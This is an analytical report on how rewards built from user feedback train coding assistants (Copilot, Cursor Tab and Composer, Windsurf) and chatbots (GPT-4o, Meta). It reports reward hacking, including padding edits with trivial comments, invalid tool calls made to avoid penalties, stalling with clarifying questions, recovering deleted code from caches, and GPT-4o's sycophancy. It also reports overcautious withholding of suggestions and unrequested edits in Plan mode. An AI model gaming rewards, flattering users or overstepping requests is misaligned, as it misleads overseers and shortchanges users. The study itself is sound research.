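A later experiment produced the same symptom from a known cause. The Microsoft teams wanted a model that could return several edits at once, so that the editor could show the next one without delay. In some training runs, they added a bonus for responses with two or more edits and a penalty for those with only one. A response earned the bonus only if a language model judge scored its quality at 0.7 or higher. Models still learned to earn it by making meaningless edits, such as adding trivial comments.

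The teams compared nine candidates trained with the bonus and nine without. The median number of edits per response was higher with the bonus (1.41 against 1.33), but the share that a judge expected users to accept was lower (30.7% against 34.4%). This is weak evidence about overall quality, because the groups differed in other ways and the judge expected slightly fewer outright rejections with the bonus. The teams removed the bonus anyway. Developers had written the bonus rule, and it didn't depend on users' decisions. Excess comments are therefore a sign that some reward favours quantity, but they don't by themselves show that acceptance is responsible.

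### Fewer suggestions and more acceptance

Copilot's next edit suggestions propose changes to code that already exists, such as renaming a variable wherever it appears. In November 2025, GitHub described the reward it used to train them. A large reasoning model graded each suggestion against written criteria, which the team updated as it found new kinds of unhelpful edits. The grade also reflected how easy the change was to read on screen. GitHub does not mention a reward for user acceptance. It used acceptance and hide rates in A/B tests to decide which trained model to release.

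The table compares each 2025 release with the model it replaced. The last column is the product of the changes in the first two columns, assuming that both groups had the same number of chances to see a suggestion.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | About the same |
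| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

In the May release, an acceptance signal favoured a model that did less. Developers had complained of too many suggestions, so GitHub made the model suggest edits less often, partly by training it on more cases where the right response was no edit. Users then saw about a fifth fewer suggestions but accepted about as many, which suggests that GitHub mostly removed suggestions that users would have rejected.

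The November release might have ranked differently on retained characters. The release shortened responses, and by this estimate users accepted slightly fewer suggestions, so they may have kept less text even though they hid suggestions less often. GitHub did not publish retained characters for these releases.

### When retention fell, Microsoft trained for length

The model that the Microsoft teams described in November 2026 handles both completions and next edits. Its reward is either 0 or 1, based on a language-model judge and automatic checks, such as whether the edited code compiles. The judge applies 14 criteria, including whether an edit is necessary.

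Users' decisions affect this reward indirectly, through the judge's instructions. The teams tested the judge on recorded cases where someone had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion, looked for patterns in its mistakes and had an agent revise its instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. If people had passively kept redundant comments in those cases, the revisions could have led the judge to pass suggestions containing them, though the requirement that edits be necessary should make this less likely.

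Retained characters influenced the training more visibly. When the teams first tried to do without the separate completion model, accepted suggestions fell by 22% and characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 19%. They suspected that some suggestions were too short, so developers accepted a promising start and later rewrote or removed it. So they had a language model rewrite 908 short or incomplete suggestions into longer ones and gave these ten times their normal weight in training. They also added a second judge, which set the reward to zero if a suggestion was incomplete. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters per edit.

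A drop in a retention measure therefore led a company to train its model to write more. The developers did this because of how they interpreted the drop, and they did not directly reward retained text. The extra characters were not necessarily padding, since the second judge looked for missing parts, such as a function without its body or a test without its assertion, and could pass a suggestion shorter than the reference if it completed the task.

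Longer suggestions did not reliably restore retention, either. Five later candidates had significantly fewer retained characters than the system they were meant to replace. The final model, tested without changes to the editor, had 13% fewer after 30 seconds. With the editor changes, the shortfall was about 3% and no longer statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that users keep whatever a model gives them, since 54% more text per insertion should then have easily raised the total. But the old system had a dedicated completion model, and the shortfall might have been larger without the longer suggestions.

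The new model may also have picked up some of the old model's habits. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) explains that the training data included suggestions generated by the original completion model and filtered by a judge. Any tendency to add extra text that survived the filter could pass to the new model without users accepting such text again.

GitHub still advises organisations that a rising acceptance rate suggests increasing trust and usefulness, but its developers have also concluded that users want different amounts of help. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes low, medium and high settings that control how often Copilot makes suggestions and how large they are. In its example, a programmer is writing a class that manages a collection of models. On the low setting,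 Copilot leaves the programmer to decide what checks the class needs. On the high setting, it adds an error for attempts to remove a model that doesn't exist, though someone who chose that setting has at least asked for that kind of addition.

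## Cursor Tab and Windsurf Tab: rewards built on the accept key

Cursor Tab, the completion feature of the Cursor editor, learns directly from users' key presses, whereas Copilot's newest completion model learns from a language-model judge and is affected by key presses only indirectly. Cursor described its method in September 2025 and reported that the model had learned to suggest less. In February 2026 the makers of Windsurf, a rival editor, announced that they had retrained Windsurf Tab to write more in each suggestion.

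Programmers don't type a request for a completion, so "unrequested" code here means code beyond the next edit the programmer has in mind. For example, a suggestion might add a line of logging after the value the programmer wanted, or repair a line the programmer is still typing.

### Cursor's training loop

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. The model predicts the user's next edit, and the editor displays the prediction if the model's confidence is high enough. The user then accepts it or doesn't. Jackson and colleagues convert that response into a reward, update the model, and send the new version (a checkpoint) to users, whose responses feed the next update. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so Cursor could update the model several times a day, whereas most AI companies release a new model every few months.

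Cursor has to hurry because the update formula averages over the actions that the current model would take, so reactions to an older model's suggestions skew the result. Suppose yesterday's model often suggested import statements and today's rarely does. Yesterday's log contains many reactions to import statements and few to whatever today's model suggests instead. Cursor therefore trains only on reactions to the current model's suggestions, known as on-policy data, and has to collect a new batch after every update.

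If the reward favours a habit that users merely tolerate, a loop this fast could strengthen it within a working day. But learning on-policy also makes silence somewhat self-sustaining, because when the model shows nothing, there is no feedback on whether the user would have welcomed a suggestion. That feedback comes only when randomness in the model's choices occasionally leads it to show a suggestion it would usually withhold.

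Cursor wanted a model that would not produce bad suggestions, rather than a filter to hide them. Copilot used such a filter. As Jackson and colleagues recount, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that it calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had taken the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Tab is more relevant to the hypothesis than a filter would be, because training can change what the suggestions contain as well as whether they appear.

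### Why a suggestion needs a 25% chance

Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it stays silent below that point. At exactly 25%, users reject three suggestions for each one they accept, and the three losses cancel the gain. Cursor can set any threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. If t were zero, rejections would carry no penalty and the model would have no incentive to stay silent.

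The model that Cursor trained with this method makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Making fewer suggestions can't quite explain the higher accept rate on its own. Even if the new model had dropped only suggestions that users would have rejected, the rate would have risen by 27% (1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27). No filter is that accurate, so the suggestions themselves probably improved too.

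The acceptance reward therefore reduced the model's initiative, much as selecting by acceptance rate did for GitHub's May 2025 release. The model could show nothing, without penalty, whenever it was unsure of a suggestion. A coding agent that has to deliver something can't withhold its whole answer, although it could still leave out the extras.

Showing fewer suggestions can also make a tool less helpful. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes work at JetBrains, another maker of programming environments, where small models were trained on users' past decisions and then used to block unpromising completions. Filtering finished suggestions raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of all code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, but these tests had at most 151 users in a group and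 the falls were not statistically significant. A larger test, with about 3,500 Kotlin programmers, used a model that decides whether to generate a completion at all. The accept rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant changes. Cursor published no comparable figure for the amount of code Tab writes.

### How products count a user who does nothing

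Most people who don't want a completion just keep typing. Cursor's help page *Tab completion* lists this as a way to reject a suggestion, alongside pressing Escape. Training on that definition treats a programmer who never looked at the suggestion the same as one who read it and found it wrong.

RLinf's reproduction of Cursor's loop treats ten seconds without a Tab press as a rejection, even if the programmer was only distracted. The rule may also work against long suggestions, since they take longer to read. RLinf has not shown how the rule performs with real programmers. The project didn't have enough users, so it had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10. The average score of the small model it trained rose from 4.5 to 6.9. This shows that the training can raise a judge's score, but it doesn't test whether ten seconds without a Tab press means that a programmer has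 rejected the code.

Other teams distinguish suggestions that users reject from those they ignore, at least when they measure results. De Moor and colleagues count ignored completions as negative examples in training, but their "cancel rate" includes only cases where the user pressed Escape, clicked the mouse or moved the cursor, which they regard as likelier signs of frustration. Microsoft's teams also report dismissed and ignored suggestions separately in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*.

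The distinction matters because programmers often reject good suggestions that come at a bad moment, as the sessions recorded by Mozannar and colleagues suggested. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out that a rejected suggestion may even have helped, for instance by reminding the programmer of a function's name while getting its arguments wrong. Counting all these rejections as failures pushes a model towards doing too little.

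### What a reward for length would change

Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the example because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and showing more suggestions there. Cursor has not published either term.

One good reason to include size is that the simple reward, like Copilot's acceptance rate, favours suggesting code in pieces. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the programmer wants a particular 40 characters. If the model suggests them all at once, its average reward is 0.25. If it suggests them in two halves, the first half also averages 0.25. The second half appears only if the user accepts the first, and is then certain to be accepted, so it adds 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The total is 0.625 for the same code.

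But a length term can also favour longer suggestions that users accept less often, as counting accepted characters does, even when each rejection carries a penalty. Suppose the reward is length × (p − 0.25), an invented formula in which p is the acceptance rate, and the model can suggest either 20 characters that users accept half the time or 60 characters that they accept 40% of the time. The short suggestion scores 20 × 0.25 = 5 and the long one 60 × 0.15 = 9. Without the length factor, the scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the short one scores higher. The model should still suggest nothing when the acceptance rate is below 25%, so training on this reward might make each suggestion longer without making suggestions more frequent. The long suggestion would score higher than the short one until its acceptance rate fell to a third.

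If the extra 40 characters are a comment that doesn't affect users' decisions, they accept the long version half the time too. It then scores 15, three times as much as the same code without the comment. The simple reward would give both versions 0.25, so it would neither encourage nor discourage the comment.

Cursor's own term may be quite different. It might penalize a rejected suggestion more when it is long, as the invented formula does, or it might discount length so heavily that padding never raises the reward. Cursor reported how often the new model makes suggestions, but not how long they are, so the 21% fall doesn't show how the term treats length.

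Length can distort a completion reward even when no users are involved. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes a training method that scores the quality of a completion, so the model gets useful feedback even when its output doesn't exactly match the project's real code. The method includes a separate reward based on length, because extra lines of code may otherwise earn undeserved credit.

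### Charging the model for the user's reading time

A more principled approach would estimate what a suggestion costs and saves the person at the keyboard. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, did this for text messages and similar writing at Meta. They estimated that a user needs 521 milliseconds to write a character with the company's experimental handwriting device, 40 to read one, and 60 to move their eyes to a suggestion and back. Subtracting the time lost from the time saved, and dividing by 521, gives

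reward = length × (a − 40/521) − 60/521,

where a is 1 if the user accepts and 0 if not. Showing nothing earns 0.

The formula treats reading as so much easier than writing that it hardly restrains the model. A 20-character suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above about 8%, far below the 25% in Cursor's example. The formula also favors length more than the invented reward does. A 20-character suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance now scores about 8, while a 60-character suggestion with a 40% chance scores about 19. The longer suggestion would score higher until its chance of acceptance fell to about 22%.

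Measurements of real users favored showing suggestions even more often. Nine people typed 42 sentences with and without suggestions, and the researchers compared each person's time on the same keystroke in both conditions. The delay did not grow with the length of the suggestion. It averaged 9 milliseconds when the suggestion matched what the person meant to type and 50 when it didn't. When Chitnis and colleagues added these delays to their simulation, the best policy for typing speed was to show a suggestion every time, however unlikely it was to be right. They point out that real users dislike this. The experiments mostly concerned single words, so the delay would probably not stay constant for a block of code that has to fit a program's logic.

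The simulated user in the typing-speed reward accepts a suggestion only if it matches the sentence they already meant to write, so every accepted character replaces a keystroke. Acceptance of code lacks this protection, because a programmer may accept a comment they would never have typed. The formula would then credit the model with saving half a second per character, even though the programmer saved no time and has one more comment to read.

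### How Windsurf trained for more code

Cognition, the company behind Devin, inherited Windsurf's Tab feature and set out to make each accepted suggestion change more code. *Windsurf Tab v2* reports that characters per prediction rose by 54% on average, with the acceptance rate held constant. Cognition criticises accept rate as a goal because a model's developer can raise it by having the model show suggestions only when it is nearly certain, which leaves users with rare and obvious suggestions. Cognition instead kept the frequency of predictions constant and judged the model by how much code it helps people write or delete.

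Part of the work did not involve rewards. Cognition cut the old system's instructions by 76%, which had been copied from Windsurf's coding agent and included examples and tools that Tab never used. It also improved how it indicated the cursor's position to the model and supplied relevant code from other files. The new training data incorporated these changes, and reinforcement learning came afterwards.

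In early training runs, the models were too aggressive, a term Cognition took from users' complaints. Developers usually train code models to produce programs that run, but a program rarely runs while someone is still typing it. If a programmer had typed only `def`, the word that begins a function in Python, a model might suggest an edit just to make the file runnable again. Cognition considers this a reward hack. It revised the reward several times and wrote new tests meant to capture what experienced developers like, then checked the result in A/B tests. It hasn't published the reward or said whether users' acceptances were part of it. Windsurf is therefore evidence of what happens when a company aims for more accepted code, but weaker evidence of what models learn when acceptance itself is the reward.

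A constant acceptance rate is impressive when suggestions get longer, because a longer suggestion contains more that can be wrong. As a rough illustration, if users accept 30% of 40-character suggestions and every character adds the same risk of rejection, they would accept only about 16% of suggestions that were 54% longer. Windsurf's acceptance rate didn't fall like this. Better context is a plausible reason, but another is that users judge a suggestion by its opening and accept the rest without checking it. Cognition's post doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it contains no figures on how much of the accepted code users later deleted. Copilot's measure of retained characters would at least partly show this.

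### When users disagree about the same model

In interviews, some Windsurf users called a model too aggressive, while others complained that the same model wasn't bold enough. Cognition responded with a setting that lets users choose how aggressive the model is.

Such disagreement is a problem for any reward that averages over all users. In the invented example earlier, programmers accepted the short suggestion 50% of the time and the long one 40% of the time. Those averages could come from two equally large groups of programmers with opposite tastes.

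| Invented example | 20-character suggestion | 60-character suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance among cautious users | 60% | 20% |
| Acceptance among bold users | 40% | 60% |
| Average acceptance | 50% | 40% |
| Average reward without length, p − 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average reward with length, length × (p − 0.25) | 5 | 9 |

A model that can't tell the groups apart learns to give everyone the short suggestion under one reward and the long suggestion under the other. In the second case, cautious users reject the code four times out of five, but the average across all users still looks healthy. Someone who saw only the cautious group might conclude that acceptance data had taught the model to overreach, while someone who saw only the bold group would think it had become more helpful.

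A setting handles this by letting users state their preference, so that it doesn't have to be inferred from the log. For Copilot's later version of this idea, Steenhoek and Abdullaev trained a single model to behave in three ways. They collected responses of varying eagerness to the same prompt, discarded the poor ones and sorted the rest by how many characters each would change. They used the smallest edits as examples for the low setting and the largest for the high one. But as they point out, the same developer may want several changes at once in a familiar pattern and only the current statement completed in delicate logic.

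De Moor and colleagues doubt that most people will adjust settings and would prefer tools that adapt to how each person works. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes one such tool, which changes the delay before a suggestion appears according to how often the developer has recently accepted suggestions. In a real deployment, acceptance rose threefold. The tool adapts the timing of suggestions but doesn't change their content.

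Averages also leave out people who switch the feature off. In *No way to make Tab autocomplete less aggressive/distracting*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complains that Tab makes several new predictions per line, most of them wrong, and suggests that Cursor hold back predictions when a slow typist keeps refusing them. The reply says that Tab has no delay setting and recommends snoozing it, which the user already does most of the time, or accepting suggestions word by word. One complaint can't show how common this is, but while Tab is off, this user sends Cursor no rejections to learn from.

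## Cursor Composer: an agent trained on whether its edits stay

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. Unlike suggestions from Cursor Tab, its edits stay unless the programmer removes or changes them. Cursor has trained Composer on how real users respond, so Composer is closer to a direct test of the hypothesis than any completion feature. But in the failure Cursor describes most fully, the agent edited too little.

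The evidence dates from early 2026, before SpaceX acquired Cursor. Cursor (2026) announced the acquisition in August, and *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build around the start of December. The editor now also offers SpaceX's own models. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks but does not mention rewards based on users' responses.

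### A new version every five hours

Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated projects. They can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate, which Jackson and colleagues give as the main reason for learning from real sessions. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano gives another reason, that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

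In Cursor's loop, which the company described in March 2026, software in the editor converts users' interactions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the signals into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users. One round takes about five hours.

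As with Tab, the speed keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that with older data, training would be more likely to keep strengthening a behaviour after it had stopped helping. Few developers worked this way in June 2026, when *The Verification Horizon* described the use of feedback in coding agents as still largely offline, with developers extracting it from old logs.

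Cursor has not published the reward, but Jackson and colleagues disclose that part of it depends on the edits Composer makes, and they judge the results partly by whether those edits persist. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define a similar measure, Keep Rate, as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. They use it to compare versions of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Persistence is therefore likely, though not certain, to be one of Composer's rewards.

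### What the Composer 1.5 test measured

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. With the improved version, the measure of agent edits persisting in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. They give no starting rates or margins of error.

The 2.28% rise in persistence may mean that Composer got better at the work, but persistence can rise for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 edits and 80 of them stay. If it writes better code and 82 stay, persistence is 82%. If it writes the same code but adds 11 harmless comments that everyone keeps, 91 of 111 edits stay, which is also about 82%. If it instead skips six risky edits, half of which users would have kept, 77 of 94 stay, which is again about 82%. Any of these changes could produce a rise as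 small as 2.28%.

Dissatisfied follow-ups are a useful second measure because a user can write "I didn't ask for that", but counting them doesn't separate this complaint from one about a bug. A user moving on to the next feature is a strong signal that nothing obvious went wrong, though Heule and Katz take it as strong evidence that the agent did its job. If users complain more readily about missing work than about extra work, a reward for avoiding complaints would favour an agent that adds tests and error handling just in case.

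Together, the two figures make it more likely that Composer improved, since padding alone would not obviously reduce complaints about broken code. Neither figure shows whether the edits that stayed included more unrequested ones. To find out, Cursor would have to label edits as requested or unrequested and compare how many of each kind the two versions made.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file, change it or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no negative reward for them.

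Training made discarded examples more common even though they received no reward. The probabilities of a model's possible actions add up to one, so when training penalises failed attempts and makes them less likely, the actions it doesn't penalise become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples instead of discarding them.

In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not punish it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues do want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid over-eager editing. But because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses", so asking more and editing less never became the worse option. Editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

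The training pushed Composer to edit less, even though its users could passively keep its edits, as users of any other agent could. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which an agent that learns from kept edits makes more and more of them.

### Why the penalty matters as much as the credit

Suppose an agent earns a credit g for each edit that users keep, loses b for each edit they reject, and gets 0 for asking a question. If p is the chance that users keep an edit, making it earns pg − (1 − p)b on average. This beats asking a question only if

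p > b / (b + g).

The 25% threshold in Cursor's example for Tab is one case. If the credit is zero, no edit ever earns more than a question, so the incentive would never reverse. Cursor has not described the actual quirk, and it may have been something else.

The table applies the formula to two invented edits: a difficult change that the user requested and would keep 60% of the time, and an unrequested comment that the user would leave in place 96% of the time.

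| Credit for a kept edit | Penalty for a rejected edit | Difficult requested change | Unrequested comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.92 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.04 |

If rejected edits carry no penalty, every edit raises the agent's expected reward, as the simple hypothesis assumes. The agent gains nothing from editing if kept edits earn no credit, so it does best by asking questions forever. A credit of 1 with a penalty of 3 is arguably worse than either extreme, because it teaches the agent to avoid the difficult work the user wanted and still add the comment. The same reward can therefore produce both cautious and overeager behaviour, since a penalty for rejected edits does little to discourage an addition that users almost never reject.

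Fixing a reward that discourages editing can also encourage unrequested edits. Switching from the reward in the last row of the table to the one in the second makes the difficult change worth attempting, but it raises the reward for the comment even more. Cursor has published a chart of how often Composer edits, which is sensible to monitor after a collapse in editing. But a recovery in the edit rate would not show whether Composer had only resumed the requested work or had also started adding to it.

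### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, since every step from collecting data to calculating rewards may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempted hack is in effect a bug report, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving.

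This argument is persuasive for some kinds of cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a project, and tests checked the result. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. When a user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted version for the agent to recover.

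However, neither of the hacks in live training depended on fooling users. Someone who gets a broken tool call or one question too many can see that the work isn't done. The rewards didn't reflect this because Cursor first discarded the examples with broken tool calls and then failed to penalize the model for edits it didn't make.

The argument fails earlier for additions the user doesn't notice, because the user has nothing to report. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it leads to a better model by definition. That is true, but whether persistence captures what users want is in dispute. In *SWE-chat*, vibe coding had both the higher survival rate and more new vulnerabilities per line. Observing edits for longer helps only if someone eventually finds the addition and removes it.

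### Fewer verdicts on longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

For the requested part of the work, this is probably right. A programmer can test a finished export button more easily than they can judge the third of the twelve edits that produce it. They can also see from the finished work whether an early change that looked unnecessary turned out to be needed, such as a helper function that four other files now use.

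The user's decision is a less clear signal about everything else in the bundle. If users can only keep or reject the whole result, a more valuable requested change can hide more harm from the additions. Users would reject a fix that saves 10 minutes if it came with an unrequested abstraction that wastes 30, but they would keep a feature that saves two hours despite the same abstraction. The agent would then lose its reward only on the short task. But a programmer who comes back to changes in 40 files may reject them all because they can't review them, which would teach the agent restraint.

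Rarer verdicts also make small effects harder to learn. Suppose users accept 80% of outcomes without a certain kind of addition and 79% with it. Training would need about 13,000 outcomes with the addition and 13,000 without it before the one-point difference was twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Cursor may have enough users for that, but the difference would be hard to detect for an addition that appears in only a few projects.

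Cursor describes a similar problem in its simulated training. When the company calculates one reward for a run of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the reward is a noisy guide to which decisions helped or hurt, and one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely affects it. *DiDPO* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, calls for assigning credit to smaller parts of a code change for much the same reason.

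Cursor can use feedback on the whole outcome without losing detail, as long as it also keeps measuring how much of the agent's code stays. Keep Rate is a fraction, so it falls slightly when a user accepts a feature but deletes one helper function. A single judgement of "satisfied" would not record that deletion.

### Rewards for brevity, style and communication

Live feedback is only part of Composer's training, and some of Cursor's other rewards discourage padding. Cursor trained the first Composer, released in October 2025, to minimise unnecessary responses. For its successor, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward based on the code's correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. The report also states that a strong agent must make the minimal changes needed to solve the task.

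Succinctness is the closest of these to a reward for staying in scope, but a three-line edit can add a feature that nobody requested, and a requested migration may need 2,000 lines.

The team added further rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating to-do items and not finishing them. It introduced some of these after noticing new behaviour, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. The report describes training in emulated Cursor sessions, with no reward from users' responses, so this is probably another case where excess comments arose for some reason other than users passively keeping them.

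A separate penalty discourages long runs. Its size is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Because the agent edits files through tool calls, extra code should add to x. But each further unit of x costs only (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as the run gets longer. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, a unit added when x is 8 costs a third of what it costs at the start. Cursor designed the curve this way so that the model would answer easy requests quickly and still think for longer about hard ones. A side effect is that an unrequested helper function costs least on long tasks, where a verdict on the whole outcome is also most likely to miss it.

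For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback in the form of short hints, inserted at points where the model could have done better. It measured how each hint changed the probabilities of the model's next words, then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. Cursor used this method for coding style and communication, among other behaviours, but did not mention a reward for staying within the scope of a request in its announcement. The method could presumably also discourage an unrequested edit once someone had identified it.

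Cursor tests for one kind of overreach. Composer 2's evaluations include an "eager editing" test, with questions the model should answer without changing any code. This test wouldn't detect an extra helper function inside a requested edit, and some unwanted edits still happened despite the testing. In *Composer 2 making changes in Plan mode*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked for a second plan and Composer carried out the changes instead. The reply calls this a known issue and suggests adding a rule that forbids edits in Plan mode, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

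## Thumbs-up and heart reactions as rewards in chatbots

Users don't have to maintain a chatbot's answer the way they maintain a file. If an answer about train times ends with an unrequested packing list, the user can skip the list without deleting it. Rating an answer is also a deliberate act, like pressing Tab, so passive keeping in the strict sense can't inflate ratings. Bundling still can, because a single rating covers the whole message, including the packing list.

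People rate very few messages. Users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated about 0.6% of its turns, according to *Scalable User Feedback via Implicit Sentiment in Developer Prompts* (2025). Users seldom express approval in words either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

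When ratings are this rare, they depend heavily on the moment as well as on the message. The chance that a message gets a thumbs-up is

P(thumbs-up) = m × s,

where m is the chance that the user rates anything at that point and s is the chance that the rating is positive. A reward model that counts silence as failure learns the product of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate 0.1% of clarifying questions and 95% of those ratings are positive, while they rate 2% of final answers and only 60% of those are positive. The final answers still score more than twelve times as high (1.2% against 0.095%). A model can therefore raise its reward by writing better messages, or by writing more of the kind that people happen to rate.

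### ChatGPT's flattering update

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known failure of a reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

Thumbs reactions can encourage a behaviour that the primary reward discourages, even when they have less weight. Suppose training maximises w₁P + w₂T, where P is the primary reward, T is the reward from thumbs, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If a compliment lowers P by a and raises T by b, training favours the compliment once w₂/w₁ exceeds a/b. With invented values of 0.1 for a and 0.3 for b, this happens once w₂ is more than a third of w₁. The same would hold for an unrequested tip that slightly lowers P but that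 some users enjoy. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

Users did like the result at first. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that people in the A/B test preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. These users actively approved of answers that served them badly, whereas a programmer may leave a helper function in place only because deleting it is a nuisance. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Praise for a bad business plan feels good to read, and the user rates it before the harm appears.

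The episode provides limited evidence about unrequested work. The model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Unrequested praise is technically extra content, but a model can be sycophantic simply by agreeing. The complaint closest to unrequested initiative came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to keep the conversation going. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say whether that meant extra questions, offers of more help or something else.

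No one outside OpenAI can say how much the thumbs contributed to the problem. The update, HH, also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks that changes that looked beneficial individually may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more direct explanation from teams that examined HH, who concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI then went back to a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, including the March version, as too sycophantic. Something was therefore already pushing the model towards flattery before HH. It may still have been users' ratings, since OpenAI described thumbs as one of the signals it uses to shape its models' behaviour.

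The model's sycophancy was easy to see once everyone had access. The rollout finished on a Friday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. Its launch checks had not included a test for sycophancy, so it relied on users to find the problem, and users who received extravagant praise for silly ideas mocked the model in public. An unneeded extra paragraph in an answer would probably not have drawn the same reaction.

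### What Meta's chatbot did for hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows much more clearly how ratings affect a chatbot, because Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

They had chosen hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users staying active. If the share of messages a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are comparisons between users, so they may only show that people who enjoy chatbots both give hearts and stay.

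Because hearts are rare, Han and colleagues raised the share of hearted messages in the training data to 10%. The resulting reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input and predicted whether a heart would follow. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

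| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% | +1% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% | −2% |

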